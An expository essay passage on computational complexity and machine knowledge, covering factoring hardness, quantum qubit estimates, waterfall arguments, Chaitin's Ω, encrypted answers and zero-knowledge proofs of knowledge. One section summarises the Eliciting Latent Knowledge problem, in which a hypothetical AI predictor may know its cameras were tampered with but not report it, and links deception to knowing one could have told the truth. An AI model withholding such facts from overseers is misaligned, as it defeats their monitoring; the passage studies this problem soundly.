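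Karp and Lipton proved that if NP is contained in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Suppose a claim has the form "for every y there is a z that fits it," where checking the fit is easy. Under their assumption, an algorithm with good advice could use the self-reduction to find a suitable z for each y. The claim is therefore equivalent to "there is an advice string with which the algorithm, for every y, outputs a z that fits." Bad advice can't make a false claim look true, because the new claim still requires each z to fit. This reverses the order of "for every" and "there is," and repeating the step shortens any longer alternation to two.

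Most theorists think the hierarchy doesn't collapse, so they doubt that short advice is enough for NP. But this gives the inference only limited support. An efficient general method for satisfiability would also collapse the hierarchy, so the theorem is no reason to think a box has a general method rather than advice. Factoring probably isn't among the hardest problems in NP, so as far as anyone knows, short advice for factoring wouldn't collapse the hierarchy. The theorem also concerns inputs of all lengths, while any real box handles inputs only up to some maximum length.

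Advice has already mattered in practice. A discrete logarithm problem gives a prime p, a base g and the remainder when g^e is divided by p, and asks for the exponent e. In 2015 the team behind the Logjam attack spent about a week on calculations for one 512-bit prime, and could then solve any instance with that prime in about a minute. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that two choices of prime and base covered 92 percent of the vulnerable servers in the team's scan. A box loaded with that week's results would seem to solve new instances almost from nothing, because most of the work would have been done beforehand and the box would do only the rest.

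### What is proved and what is assumed

Aaronson traces the open question whether P = NP to a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel considered a machine that looks for a proof of at most n symbols. It could try all of the roughly 2^n possible strings, but for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. He asked whether some method might need only about n or n² steps, and thought that a machine using it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms.

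Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave much of step 2 open. If factoring products of two random primes is hard on average, then one-way functions exist. If one-way functions exist, some problems in NP are hard on average, and therefore P ≠ NP. Nobody knows how to reverse any of these implications, so factoring could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.

The evidence that factoring is hard is people's failure to find a fast method. Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that there was no theoretical reason why it should be hard, and that confidence in its hardness rested on ignorance of a fast method after more than twenty years of intense research. Three decades later, no efficient method for ordinary computers is publicly known. Even the running time usually quoted for the number field sieve, roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n, depends on unproved conjectures, as Aaronson notes. The best proven running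 time is roughly 2 raised to the square root of n.

But in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time. His algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 8051, for example, we can divide successive powers of 2 by 8051 and keep the remainders, which repeat every 1,968 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 2^984 leaves a remainder of 1163, and 1163² leaves a remainder of 1. So 8051 divides 1163² − 1, which equals 1162 × 1164. Euclid's algorithm finds that 8051 shares the factor 83 with 1162 and the factor 97 with 1164. Some starting numbers don't give a useful result, so we may need to try others besides 2.

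For a large number, the slow part is finding the length of the cycle. A quantum computer puts many exponents into a superposition, a combined state in which one calculation acts on all of them. Reading the result would normally reveal only one exponent and its remainder, so before the reading, Shor's algorithm applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the readings cluster around values that reveal the length of the cycle. An ordinary computer then calculates the length from those readings and uses it to find the factors.

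*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalizes the attack on 2048-bit RSA keys in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. Each attempt fails with probability at most one half, so the probability that three attempts all fail is at most one in eight. The paper uses an estimate that the circuit needs about 6,190 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, assuming that they make no errors.

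Real qubits make many errors, so a machine needs extra qubits to correct them. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut his and Martin Ekerå's 2019 estimate from 20 million qubits to under a million, mainly by using approximate arithmetic and storing idle qubits more compactly. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduced the estimate to under 100,000 with more efficient error-correcting codes. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, considered machines made of individually trapped atoms, and Pappalardo and colleagues considered "cat qubits," which suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

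| Estimate for a 2048-bit number | Qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, larger version | 610,530 | 1.25 hours |

The rows assume different hardware, so the table doesn't show how fast machines have improved. Cain and colleagues also describe designs with 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, which would take far longer than 97 days. They put the most advanced processors of early 2026 at a few hundred qubits at most. The smallest figure in the table requires each cat qubit to go about a hundred years between errors of the suppressed kind, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval is only an hour, about 45,000 qubits are needed. CHIP's *Szyfrowanie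 bankowe może paść w 90 minut* (2026) says that nobody has peer-reviewed this estimate and that the company behind it, Alice & Bob, has an obvious interest in promoting cat qubits.

### From hardness to work

Pappalardo and colleagues make an argument much like step 4. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor a 2048-bit RSA number in a reasonable time, so they regard a successful run as strong evidence that a quantum computer did the calculation. Here the output is evidence of the kind of work as well as the amount. But the argument depends on the same assumption about what people know, since a secret classical method would produce the same two primes. It also assumes that nobody gave the machine the factors.

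What we can infer from a correct answer varies with the assumption:

- If all we assume is that P ≠ NP, then no efficient algorithm solves every instance of satisfiability. A tester sees only some instances, and in Heuristica the box could pass every realistic test with a method that works only on easy ones. This gives step 4 almost no support.
- If a problem is hard on average for all efficient algorithms, frequent success on fresh instances means that something did more computation than any efficient algorithm does, or that the answers came from whoever made up the instances.
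- If all we assume is that nobody has published an efficient method, there is one more possibility, that the box uses an unpublished one. This assumption is the best fit for a box that factors in a second, and it supports the claim that real solving took place.

None of these assumptions shows where or when the solving happened. Factoring RSA-250, the record before RSA-260, took about 2,700 core-years, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). A box that prints those factors today could have copied them, but if it had printed them in 2019, someone would have had to do a comparable amount of computation, find a better method, or get the primes from whoever chose them.

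Hardness also doesn't show whether anything understood the work. The assumptions limit what a procedure can achieve in a given number of steps, and the limits are the same whether the procedure is a mathematician's careful method, universal search or the buggy sorting program that prints prime factors. Rogaway's stronger theorems apply equally to an attacker who uses a sealed device and to one whose brain happens to do the task well. He observes that neither attacker needs to know what happens inside the device or brain, and his proofs still work because they use only the answers.

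## Answers in code, and who does the work of decoding them

When the box prints 83 and 97, the reader only has to understand decimal digits. If it instead printed a string of letters that the reader had to turn into numbers using a thick manual, the reader might end up doing the factoring without realising it. The same could happen before the box starts, if someone has to put each question into a special form. In step 4 we credit the system with the work of solving, so we have to ask how much of that work happens in preparing the question or reading the reply.

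### Computing with a waterfall

Some philosophers have argued that any object computes anything if we may interpret its states however we like. Aaronson discusses a version of this argument about a waterfall. Physical laws take each starting state of the water to a later state, and if the laws are reversible, different starting states lead to different later states. Four starting states, s1 to s4, would then lead to four different later states, t1 to t4. Here are three ways to label these states.

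| Start → end | First labelling | Second labelling | Third labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 → t1 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 15 → 3 |
| s2 → t2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 4 | 77 → 7 |
| s3 → t3 | 3 → 4 | 3 → 1 | 221 → 13 |
| s4 → t4 | 4 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 8051 → 83 |

Under the first labelling, the waterfall multiplies a number by 3 and gives the remainder after division by 5. Under the second, it multiplies by 2 instead of 3. Under the third, it finds the smaller prime factor of each number, including 8051. The water moves the same way in all three cases. If the waterfall had enough states, we could also find a labelling under which it plays chess.

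Hilary Putnam gave a detailed argument of this kind in 1988, and John Searle claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. As Shagrir points out, such claims threaten the view that to have a mind is to implement the right computation, because a person and a rock would implement the same computations. They would also make step 4 empty, since every rock would do the work of factoring.

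Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. His example alternates between states A and B, so in seven steps it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A rock's states between 12:00 and 12:07 can be matched to this sequence. Putnam argues that the rock's complete physical state never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. He labels its states during the first minute s1, those during the second s2, and so on up to s7, then groups s1, s3, s5 and s7 as "a" and s2, s4 and s6 as "b." The rock then alternates between a and b, just as the automaton alternates between A and B. We could do the same for any other automaton that takes no input.

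### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that the rock matches only what the automaton did on one run, while the automaton's rules also cover what it would have done in other circumstances. A real implementation has to go from a to b however it came to be in a, but if the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state outside both groups. And if the rules mention a state C that never came up, nothing in the rock corresponds to it. Chalmers doesn't rely on the more obvious complaint that the groups are arbitrary, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

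Similarly, labelling a waterfall's final state "83" after the fact tells us nothing about what the waterfall would have done with 8053.

Chalmers then shows that Putnam could meet much of this objection if the rock contained a clock, which reliably passes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the other dial settings supply states for the parts of the automaton that the actual run never reached. Any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that automata without input have too little structure to describe a mind.

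A similar trick works for a factoring box, even though it takes input. Chalmers compares a machine that simply prints 0 whatever number we enter with one that also always prints 0, but only after an exhaustive calculation of whether the number is prime. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second's computation, although it never tests whether the number is prime. Chalmers finds this result quite counterintuitive.

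Chalmers's solution is to describe a state as a list of parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and must change as the rules require, given the states of the other parts. To fake this, every part would need to contain a record of all the others. A fake with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. Such fakes are logically possible, so he admits that his account needs another condition, perhaps that the same kind of mechanism must produce each transition. He leaves the details open.

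On this account, whether a box runs trial division or looks up a table is a matter of fact, because the parts of its memory would depend on one another differently in each case. A box might also run two computations at once, and Shagrir worries that one system could then have several minds simultaneously. Chalmers accepts this possibility and suggests attributing a mind to a system together with one of the computations it implements. The possibility is less troubling for know-how, since we already say that one computer can contain both a factoring program and a chess program.

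*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) disputes whether what a system would have done can matter so much. Bishop defends a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open system goes through the trace of a given automaton running a program. This is a serious challenge if the question is about consciousness. Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's suggestion that blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could not change what the system experiences.

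Idle parts clearly matter for know-how. If we delete the code that handles large factors while the box is factoring 8051, that run continues unchanged, but the box can no longer factor many of the numbers it could before. So the trace of a single run isn't enough for knowing how to factor, whoever is right about consciousness.

### Translations that do all the work

Aaronson replies to the waterfall argument by imagining someone who wants to use a waterfall to play chess. They would need an efficient procedure for turning each chess position into a starting state of the water, and for turning the final state into a good move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would compute the move itself and make no essential use of the waterfall.

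Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well, uses similar amounts of time and memory, and doesn't consult one. If he is right, the waterfall has nothing to do with chess, whoever interprets it. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Aaronson says we can't be sure what the translation would look like without detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls.

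The third labelling in the table shows what he means. To write 83 beside t4, we already had to know that 83 is a factor of 8051, and once we know that, we don't need the waterfall. A chess computer is different, because most people who use one would play worse without it.

Complexity theorists have faced a similar difficulty. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for it can solve every other problem in NP. This definition picks out the hardest problems in NP. But if we define "P-complete" in the same way, every problem in P is P-complete, because the algorithm can ignore the oracle and solve the other problems itself, just as the chess player can ignore the waterfall.

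To avoid this, theorists restrict the algorithm that does the translating. They often let it read an input of length n but give it only about log n bits of working memory. For an input of a million bits, this is a small multiple of 20 bits, enough to keep track of a few positions in the input. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that such an algorithm can't solve every problem in P by itself. So if it solves them all with the help of an oracle, the oracle is probably doing some of the work.

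Aaronson argues that a claim that two computations are equivalent, such as a chess computation and a waterfall simulation, has content only if we can translate between them using a kind of computation too weak to solve either problem.

We can apply this to a box that prints 1,968 when asked to factor 8,051. That number is the cycle length that Shor's algorithm looks for, and quick arithmetic turns it into 83 and 97. If factoring has no efficient method, this arithmetic can't factor large numbers without the cycle length, so the hard part must have been done before the reader received it. But if an efficient method exists, a reader limited to efficient procedures might be doing the factoring, and we would have to restrict the reader further. So deciding who did the work can depend on the same unproved assumptions as deciding whether the problem is hard.

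### Printing the number back

Suppose that when someone enters 8051, the box prints "8051." Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so this output contains all the information needed to determine the factors. Yet the box hasn't solved anything, because the reader already had the number 8051 and still has to do all the factoring.

The way a question is written can also contain the answer. Aaronson notes that factoring would be trivial if numbers were already written as products of primes. For example, 8051 might be written as "the 23rd prime times the 25th prime." A box that accepted only this notation could answer every factoring question by copying out its input. Whoever translated ordinary numbers into the notation would have to do the factoring.

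That translation is as hard as factoring, since its result is the factorisation. The new notation also makes some other arithmetic hard. Doubling a number only adds a 2 to its list of primes, but adding 1 changes the whole list. Adding 1 to 8051, for example, gives 8052, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61. If we could add 1 quickly in this notation, we could factor any number quickly by building it up from 1. For 8051, this would take 12 doublings and at most 12 additions of 1.

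Aaronson requires a "reasonable" encoding of the waterfall's states, and he anticipates the suspicion that this assumes what he wants to prove. He replies that stating a computational problem always means committing to a way of writing its inputs and outputs. If encoding a waterfall's states already required solving chess problems, calling the task only a waterfall simulation would be misleading.

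### The digits of Ω

Other outputs would help a reader, but only after an impossibly long wait. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined one such output, a number called Ω.

Ω is the probability that a universal computer eventually stops when coin tosses determine each binary digit of its program. The computer uses a format in which no program is the beginning of another. Each program of l digits that stops contributes 2^(−l) to Ω. The exact value of Ω depends on the choice of universal computer.

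According to Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site, the first n bits of Ω would let us decide whether each program of up to n bits ever halts. For example, suppose a toy computer has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, and only 10 and 111 halt. Then Ω is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, which is 0.011 in binary. Someone who knows these digits can work out which programs halt as follows.

1. Run all four programs side by side, and keep a running total of the contributions of those that have halted.
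2. When 10 halts, the total is 1/4. This is still less than 3/8, so keep going.
3. When 111 halts, the total reaches 3/8. If 0 or 110 halted later, the total would rise to at least 1/2, which is more than Ω. So neither of them ever halts.

The method is the same for a universal computer, even though it has infinitely many programs. Once the total reaches the value given by the first n digits, any further program of n digits or fewer would push it above Ω.

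A short program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so a modest number of digits would settle the conjecture and many others like it. *Hard-to-describe numbers* (2002) credits a 1979 paper by Charles Bennett with the well-known remark that a number of this kind contains "an enormous amount of wisdom in a very small space."

The problem is how long this takes. By the time the total is high enough, every program of up to n digits that will ever halt has halted. If we could calculate an upper limit on this time from n, we could decide halting without Ω by running each program until the limit. But no algorithm can decide halting for every program, so as n grows, the wait eventually exceeds any limit an algorithm could calculate.

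A cleverer way of reading Ω wouldn't avoid this. That follows from the randomness of Ω's digits and two facts in *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, by Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz. First, anyone with a list of all the halting answers could compute every computable sequence of yes-or-no answers in polynomial time. Second, if a random sequence helps to compute some computable sequence within a calculable time limit, an algorithm can compute the same sequence without help within another calculable limit, which depends only on the first. So if we could read the halting answers off Ω within a calculable limit, there would be a single calculable limit within which algorithms could compute every computable sequence. No such limit exists, because for any calculable limit, some computable sequence takes longer to compute.

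Calude, Dinneen and Shu used Java programs and mathematical proofs to compute the first 64 bits of Ω for a particular computer. They first solved the halting problem for its programs of up to 84 bits, then calculated the bits of Ω from the results. They therefore had the halting answers before they had any bits of Ω to decode.

Ω shows that Aaronson's lesson isn't enough to pick out usable answers. The procedure for reading Ω is an ordinary algorithm, which can't solve the halting problem by itself, so the digits, unlike the number 8051, contribute to the answer. But ten thousand of them would be of little use to a mathematician who wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. For an output to count as a solution, the reader must be unable to solve the problem alone but able to decode the output in a reasonable time.

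Ω lacks what Bennett calls logical depth, which is roughly the time an algorithm needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest description is about as long as the string itself and the algorithm does little more than copy it out.

Suppose we list programs in order and write 1 for each one that halts and 0 for each one that doesn't. The first 1,000 entries contain very little information, because we can work them all out from the number of those programs that halt, which takes about ten binary digits to write. We run all 1,000 programs until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. But the run may be extremely long, and Bennett proved that the full sequence is deep.

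Ω encodes the same answers in far fewer digits, but it is random and therefore shallow. Juedes and colleagues explain that depth represents the computational work that has gone into organising information. A reader can look up the results of this work in the halting sequence, but has to redo the work to get them from Ω.

A table of factors is also deep, at least by known methods, because a short program can produce it, but only after a great many steps. Its depth is a reason to think that a long computation produced it, but we can't tell from the depth whether the box did the computing. The two factors of RSA-260 would probably look shallow on their own, since whoever set the puzzle presumably chose them at random. As far as anyone knows, they are deep only in relation to RSA-260, because a short program can derive them from that number but needs a very long time to do so.

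### An answer split in two

Someone trying to decode a message encrypted with a one-time pad, without the key, lacks information rather than time. Suppose the solution to a puzzle is 1011, perhaps representing true or false values for four variables. We toss a coin four times and get the key 0110. We compare the solution with the key, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ.

| | |
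|---|---|
| Solution | 1011 |
| Key | 0110 |
| Enciphered solution | 1101 |

Comparing 1101 with 0110 in the same way gives 1011 again.

Someone who sees only 1101 learns nothing about the solution. The key 1101 would have produced the same string from the solution 0000, and the key 0010 would have produced it from 1111. Each of the 16 possible solutions matches exactly one key, and all the keys were equally likely. The string 0110 reveals nothing about the solution either, since we chose it by tossing coins. Even unlimited computing power doesn't change this. If the puzzle has a quick check, we could try all 16 keys and check each result, but this is the same as trying all 16 solutions, so having 1101 would save no work.

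If one box stores 0110 and another stores 1101, only the two together contain the solution. Comparing four pairs of digits takes almost no time and is far too simple to solve a hard puzzle, so the pair gives the reader a solution by the standard that ruled out 8051 and Ω.

This standard still leaves room for cheating. If the solution is 1011 and someone scratches four arbitrary binary digits on a rock, say 0001, the key 1010 turns them into the solution. We could claim that the rock contained the solution all along and the key merely revealed it, even though we made the key from the solution. This is the waterfall argument on a smaller scale.

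We can't tell from the strings alone which one someone made from the solution. We could equally well have tossed coins to get 1101 and then worked out 0110. To find out where the solving happened, we need to know how the strings were made, and especially whether either depended on the solution. Reusing one key on new puzzles would also show that the rock isn't doing the solving, since a key that fits one solution will usually give nonsense for the next.

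### Keys inside and outside the system

A program could store a list of encrypted answers along with the key. When someone asks a question, it finds the encrypted answer, decrypts it and prints it in plain text. Searching its memory for "1011" finds nothing, but the program can still print 1011 on request because it contains the decoder.

This program is still a lookup table. Deciphering an answer takes computation, but that computation has nothing to do with factoring or any other problem whose answers the program stores. So we have no more reason to say that the program knows how to solve anything than we do for a plain table. It also needs at least about as much room as a plain table, because enciphering a list of answers doesn't make it shorter, so the limits on the size of a table still apply.

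A second program could store the same enciphered answers but print them as they are, leaving the reader to decipher them. A reader with the key gets the same answers from either program, but only the first program can use the answers itself. For example, it can decipher the factors of 8051 and use them to tell someone that 8051 isn't prime. If belief partly depends on how a state affects reasoning and behaviour, the first program comes much closer than the second to believing its answers.

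How well the second system can use its answers also depends on where we draw its boundary. If we count the reader with the key as part of the system, it can use its answers as well as the first can.

A box could do all the work of solving a problem without being able to read the result. Aaronson mentions fully homomorphic encryption, a class of methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry announced the first such method in 2009. The output is gibberish to whoever does the computing, but someone with the key can read it and recognise it as correct.

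Suppose we encrypt a 260-digit number in this way, and a box runs a factoring algorithm on it. In practice this would be far slower than ordinary factoring. The box performs every step of the algorithm, and decrypting the result is much too easy to count as factoring, so step 4 holds. But without the key, the box can't decrypt the factors, or even the number it factored. If having a working algorithm is enough to know how to factor, the box seems to know how, but it is hard to see how it could know its answers. Aaronson leaves open what such methods imply about the meaning of computations.

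### Measuring how readable an answer is

The cases so far suggest that a system knows an answer only if a simple enough procedure could read it out. The researcher Abram Demski tried to make this precise in a 30 March 2022 post, *ELK Computational Complexity: Three Levels of Difficulty*, listed under LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

The abbreviation ELK comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report about a hypothetical AI model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. The model might have information that the cameras don't show, such as that someone has tampered with them. The problem is how to train it to report such facts. Demski calls the model the Predictor and considers a second program, the Reporter, that answers questions by examining the Predictor's internal activity.

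On one definition, the Predictor knows whatever anyone could infer from its activity. Demski thinks this credits it with far too much knowledge. If it knows how someone has set up a row of dominoes, it would also have to know how they will fall, however much calculation that takes. On the same definition, a box that stored the number 8051 would know the number's factors.

He illustrates a stricter idea with an imaginary book that explains SuperSort, a sorting algorithm better than any we have. Someone who owns the book knows, in a practical sense, how to write SuperSort, because they can look it up if we ask them to speed up a program that sorts things. Someone who owns only an encrypted copy lacks this practical knowledge, because they would have to try another approach.

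Demski proposes a measure called L-knowledge. Let X be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. A reading program examines the full record of the Predictor's computation in some situation and outputs two bits. The first bit indicates whether the program answers or abstains. If it answers, the second bit indicates whether X is true, and it has to be right. The Predictor has L-knowledge of X in that situation if some such program doesn't abstain and has K + log T below L, where K is the program's length and T is its running time.

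With logarithms to base 2, a program of 500 bits that runs for 1,024 steps scores 510. Doubling the running time raises the score by one, as does adding one bit to the program. Either change also roughly doubles the running time of universal search, which is about 2^K × T for a program of K bits that runs for T steps. The score, K + log T, is the logarithm of that running time.

The option to abstain allows for facts that the Predictor knows only in some situations. Without it, the Predictor would know X only if a program could read X off the Predictor's activity in every situation. Requiring the program to be right only in the situation at hand wouldn't fix this, because one very short program always outputs "yes," another always outputs "no," and one of them is bound to be right. The same problem arose with the program that only prints 83 and 97.

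Demski concedes that his definition has several weaknesses:

- A version of the same trick still works. A program could recognise one particular situation, give the right answer there and abstain everywhere else. This needs a longer program, but if L is high enough, the Predictor will have L-knowledge of everything.
- A program that is right 95 percent of the time counts for nothing. Demski suggests that a relaxed definition could allow some errors, but he doesn't develop one.
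- It isn't obvious that every case of real knowledge is a case of L-knowledge. He conjectures that if a system makes plans that depend on X, it has L-knowledge of X for some fairly low L.
- A suitable reading program might be easy to run but practically impossible to find.

He worries less about giving the Predictor too much credit, because a Reporter that reveals facts the Predictor didn't really know does no harm for safety purposes. Giving too much credit is a more serious fault when the question is what a system knows.

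It is also a likely one, because the logarithm makes even long running times add little to the score. A reading program that runs for two thousand years at a billion steps a second scores only about 66 more than one that finishes in a single step. If a system merely stores 8051, a reading program can find the factors by trial division in 82 steps, which adds less than 7 to its score. Unless L is very low, the system then has L-knowledge of the factors, even though the reading program did all the factoring.

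Following Aaronson's lesson, we could correct this by comparing the best score of a program that sees the system's activity with the best score of one that sees only the question. A system would then get no credit for storing 8051, a little for storing 83, and much more for storing a factor of a 260-digit number. But to be sure of the best score from the question alone, we would have to prove that no short, fast program can factor the number by itself, and nobody knows how to do that.

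The measure distinguishes the two programs with enciphered answers. Suppose the key has 128 bits. If the key is in the program's memory, a short reading program can find it there and decipher the answers, unless the programmer has deliberately obscured how the program works. If only the user has the key, the reading program must either contain the key, which adds 128 bits to its length, or try every possible key, which adds about 128 to the logarithm of its running time. Either option raises the score by about 128. The box that factors encrypted numbers gets a similarly high score, even though it carries out every step of the factoring.

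Demski also describes a stricter level, at which a system must know what it knows. In his example, someone is convinced that water consists of tiny demons but makes all the predictions that a chemist would. A slightly different version of this person could report the chemist's view, so by the looser standard they know it, but they don't know that they do. Demski thinks this level matters for deception, because a system can deceive us about something only if it knows that it could have told the truth. He had no formal definition of this level.

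## The cryptographic definition: a machine knows what can be extracted from it

The security of many systems depends on what a machine knows, so cryptographers needed to define this decades before Demski proposed his measure. A login system, for example, should admit only people who know a secret key. Under the cryptographers' definition, roughly, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure can extract it from the machine. The procedure only exchanges messages with the machine, whereas Demski's reading program examines the machine's internal activity.

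### Knowledge and information

The idea began with *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which asked how much knowledge a proof has to give away. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines of a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The obvious way to prove that a graph has one is to show it, but then the audience also learns the route, which may have been very hard to find.

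They distinguished knowledge from information. On their account, a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the recipient could not feasibly have done. A thousand random bits contain a thousand bits of information but convey no knowledge, because the recipient could have produced them by tossing coins. RSA-260 determines its own factors, so a message containing them gives no new information to anyone who has the number, but before September 2026 it would have conveyed a great deal of knowledge.

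Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with formal models in which every participant has unlimited computing power and knows every logical consequence of what they know. In those models, people are ignorant only of events they haven't witnessed, such as the result of someone else's coin toss. In Goldwasser and colleagues' model, everyone can see the object, and people are ignorant because they can't compute enough about it. So what counts as knowledge depends on the recipient's computing resources.

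To explain how they measure knowledge, they describe a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can write conversations just like the ones the two of them would have, there is no point in calling. If the reporter has only a one in four chance of producing such a conversation, the officer may convey up to two bits of knowledge. Each further halving of the chance raises that limit by one bit.

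A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns essentially nothing except that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, require that even a cheating verifier could have computed everything it sees on its own, once it knew the claim was true. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes such a proof as strong evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it.

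Cryptographers had to define what a machine knows partly to prevent cheating. In the earlier test for whether two graphs differ, the verifier secretly scrambles one of them and asks the prover which it was. An honest verifier learns nothing from the reply because it already knows which graph it scrambled. A dishonest one could send a third graph that it found elsewhere and learn which of the two it matches. To prevent this, the prover can refuse to answer until the verifier proves that it knows how to relabel one of the two graphs to get the graph it sent. We then need to define what such a proof would establish.

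### Building the definition

Proving that a suitable relabelling exists isn't enough to show knowledge of it. Lindell points out in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge* that a shortest path from A to B always exists, but you may not know it. He starts from the idea that a student knows the material if she can output it. By analogy, a machine knows a witness if it can output it. A machine that prints the witness clearly qualifies, but a useful definition also has to cover machines that never print it, so we need to say what "can" means for them.

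The suggestion that a machine knows a witness if some machine outputs it is far too weak, because the second machine may have nothing to do with the first. For any witness, there is a program that prints it, just as there is a short program that prints a SHA-1 collision, so by this definition every machine would know every witness.

A better suggestion, though still too broad, is that a machine knows a witness if an efficient program, called an extractor, can output the witness when given access to the machine. The extractor can send the machine any messages and read the replies, but it might not need them. An extractor with the factors of RSA-260 built in could output them when given access to any machine, including one that contains no information about the factors.

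The remedy is to require one extractor that works for every instance and every machine that convinces the verifier. The extractor can't store witnesses for infinitely many instances. If it outputs a witness it hasn't stored, it must have obtained that witness from the machine or computed it. If finding witnesses is hard, the extractor generally can't compute them without using the machine.

### Knowledge error and running time

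Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, turned this idea into the definition that cryptographers commonly use. Let p(x) be the probability that a prover convinces the verifier on the instance x, and let κ(x) be the knowledge error, which is roughly the probability that a prover could pass without knowing a witness. A verifier tests for knowledge of witnesses with error κ if it meets two conditions:

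- Some prover always convinces it, on every instance that has a witness.
- There is one extractor and one constant c such that, for every prover and every instance x that has a witness, if p(x) > κ(x), the extractor outputs a witness in an expected number of steps of at most |x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)).

Here |x| is the length of the instance, and each question to the prover counts as one step, however long the prover takes to answer.

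For example, suppose a prover claims to know how to relabel graph G1 to get graph G2. It sends a randomly relabelled copy of G1, and the verifier picks one of the two graphs at random and asks for a relabelling that turns it into the copy. A prover who knows how to get from G1 to G2 can always answer, but one who doesn't can still pass half the time by guessing which graph the verifier will pick and sending a relabelled copy of that one, so the knowledge error is 1/2. The extractor needs at most 4 × |x|^c steps on average if a prover passes three quarters of the time, and at most 100 × |x|^c if it passes only 51 percent of the time. Twenty rounds in a row reduce the knowledge error to about one in a million.

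Earlier definitions, by Feige, Fiat and Shamir and by Tompa and Woll, required extraction only from provers whose probability of success was non-negligible, meaning at least 1/n^c for some fixed c on all long enough instances, where n is the length. Cryptographers safely ignore negligible probabilities, which eventually fall below 1/n^c for every c. But some probabilities are neither negligible nor non-negligible. Bellare and Goldreich imagine a prover that succeeds with probability 1/n on some formulas, 1/n² on others, 1/n³ on others and so on, with infinitely many formulas of each kind. Its success isn't negligible, because its probability is 1/n on infinitely many formulas, but the earlier definitions didn't require extraction from it, because for every c that probability is also below 1/n^c on infinitely many formulas.

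This gap matters when a proof of knowledge is one step in a larger protocol. Suppose Alice agrees to send Bob the solution to a puzzle only if he proves that he knows it. To show that she reveals nothing new, cryptographers describe an efficient program that imitates her without being given the solution. The program uses the extractor to get the solution from Bob. Extraction may take a long time if Bob rarely succeeds, but then the program rarely needs it. Lindell calculates the average for a protocol with no knowledge error. If Bob's proof succeeds with probability p, the program needs the extractor with probability p, and extraction takes some polynomial divided by p steps, so on average it adds only a polynomial number of steps.

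The definition also applies to provers that no efficient machine could imitate. Bellare and Goldreich strongly disagree with researchers who had claimed that it makes no sense to talk about the knowledge of a machine with unlimited computing power. They treat a prover as a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply to the conversation so far, without assuming that anyone could compute the rule. In Shamir's interactive proof for PSPACE, the prover may be vouching for a computation with exponentially many steps. Bellare and Goldreich show how an efficient extractor could obtain the state halfway through that computation from the prover, so they can say that the prover knows it.

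### A worked example

The cryptographer Claus Schnorr designed a protocol that lets a prover show that it knows a secret exponent. In a toy version, we take powers of 2 and keep only their remainders after division by 23. Since 2^11 = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1, the remainders repeat every 11 steps, so we can replace any exponent with its remainder after division by 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and its public key is h = 13, because 2^7 = 128 leaves a remainder of 13.

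The prover has to show that it knows the exponent. Proving only that a suitable exponent exists would be pointless, because every power of 2 has one. The steps below follow the general form given in lecture slides from TU Graz.

1. The prover picks a random number r, say 3, and sends the commitment 2^3 = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10.
3. The prover sends the response z = r + cx, here 3 + 7c.
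4. The verifier accepts if 2^z equals 8 × 13^c.

| Challenge c | Response z | 2^z | 8 × 13^c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
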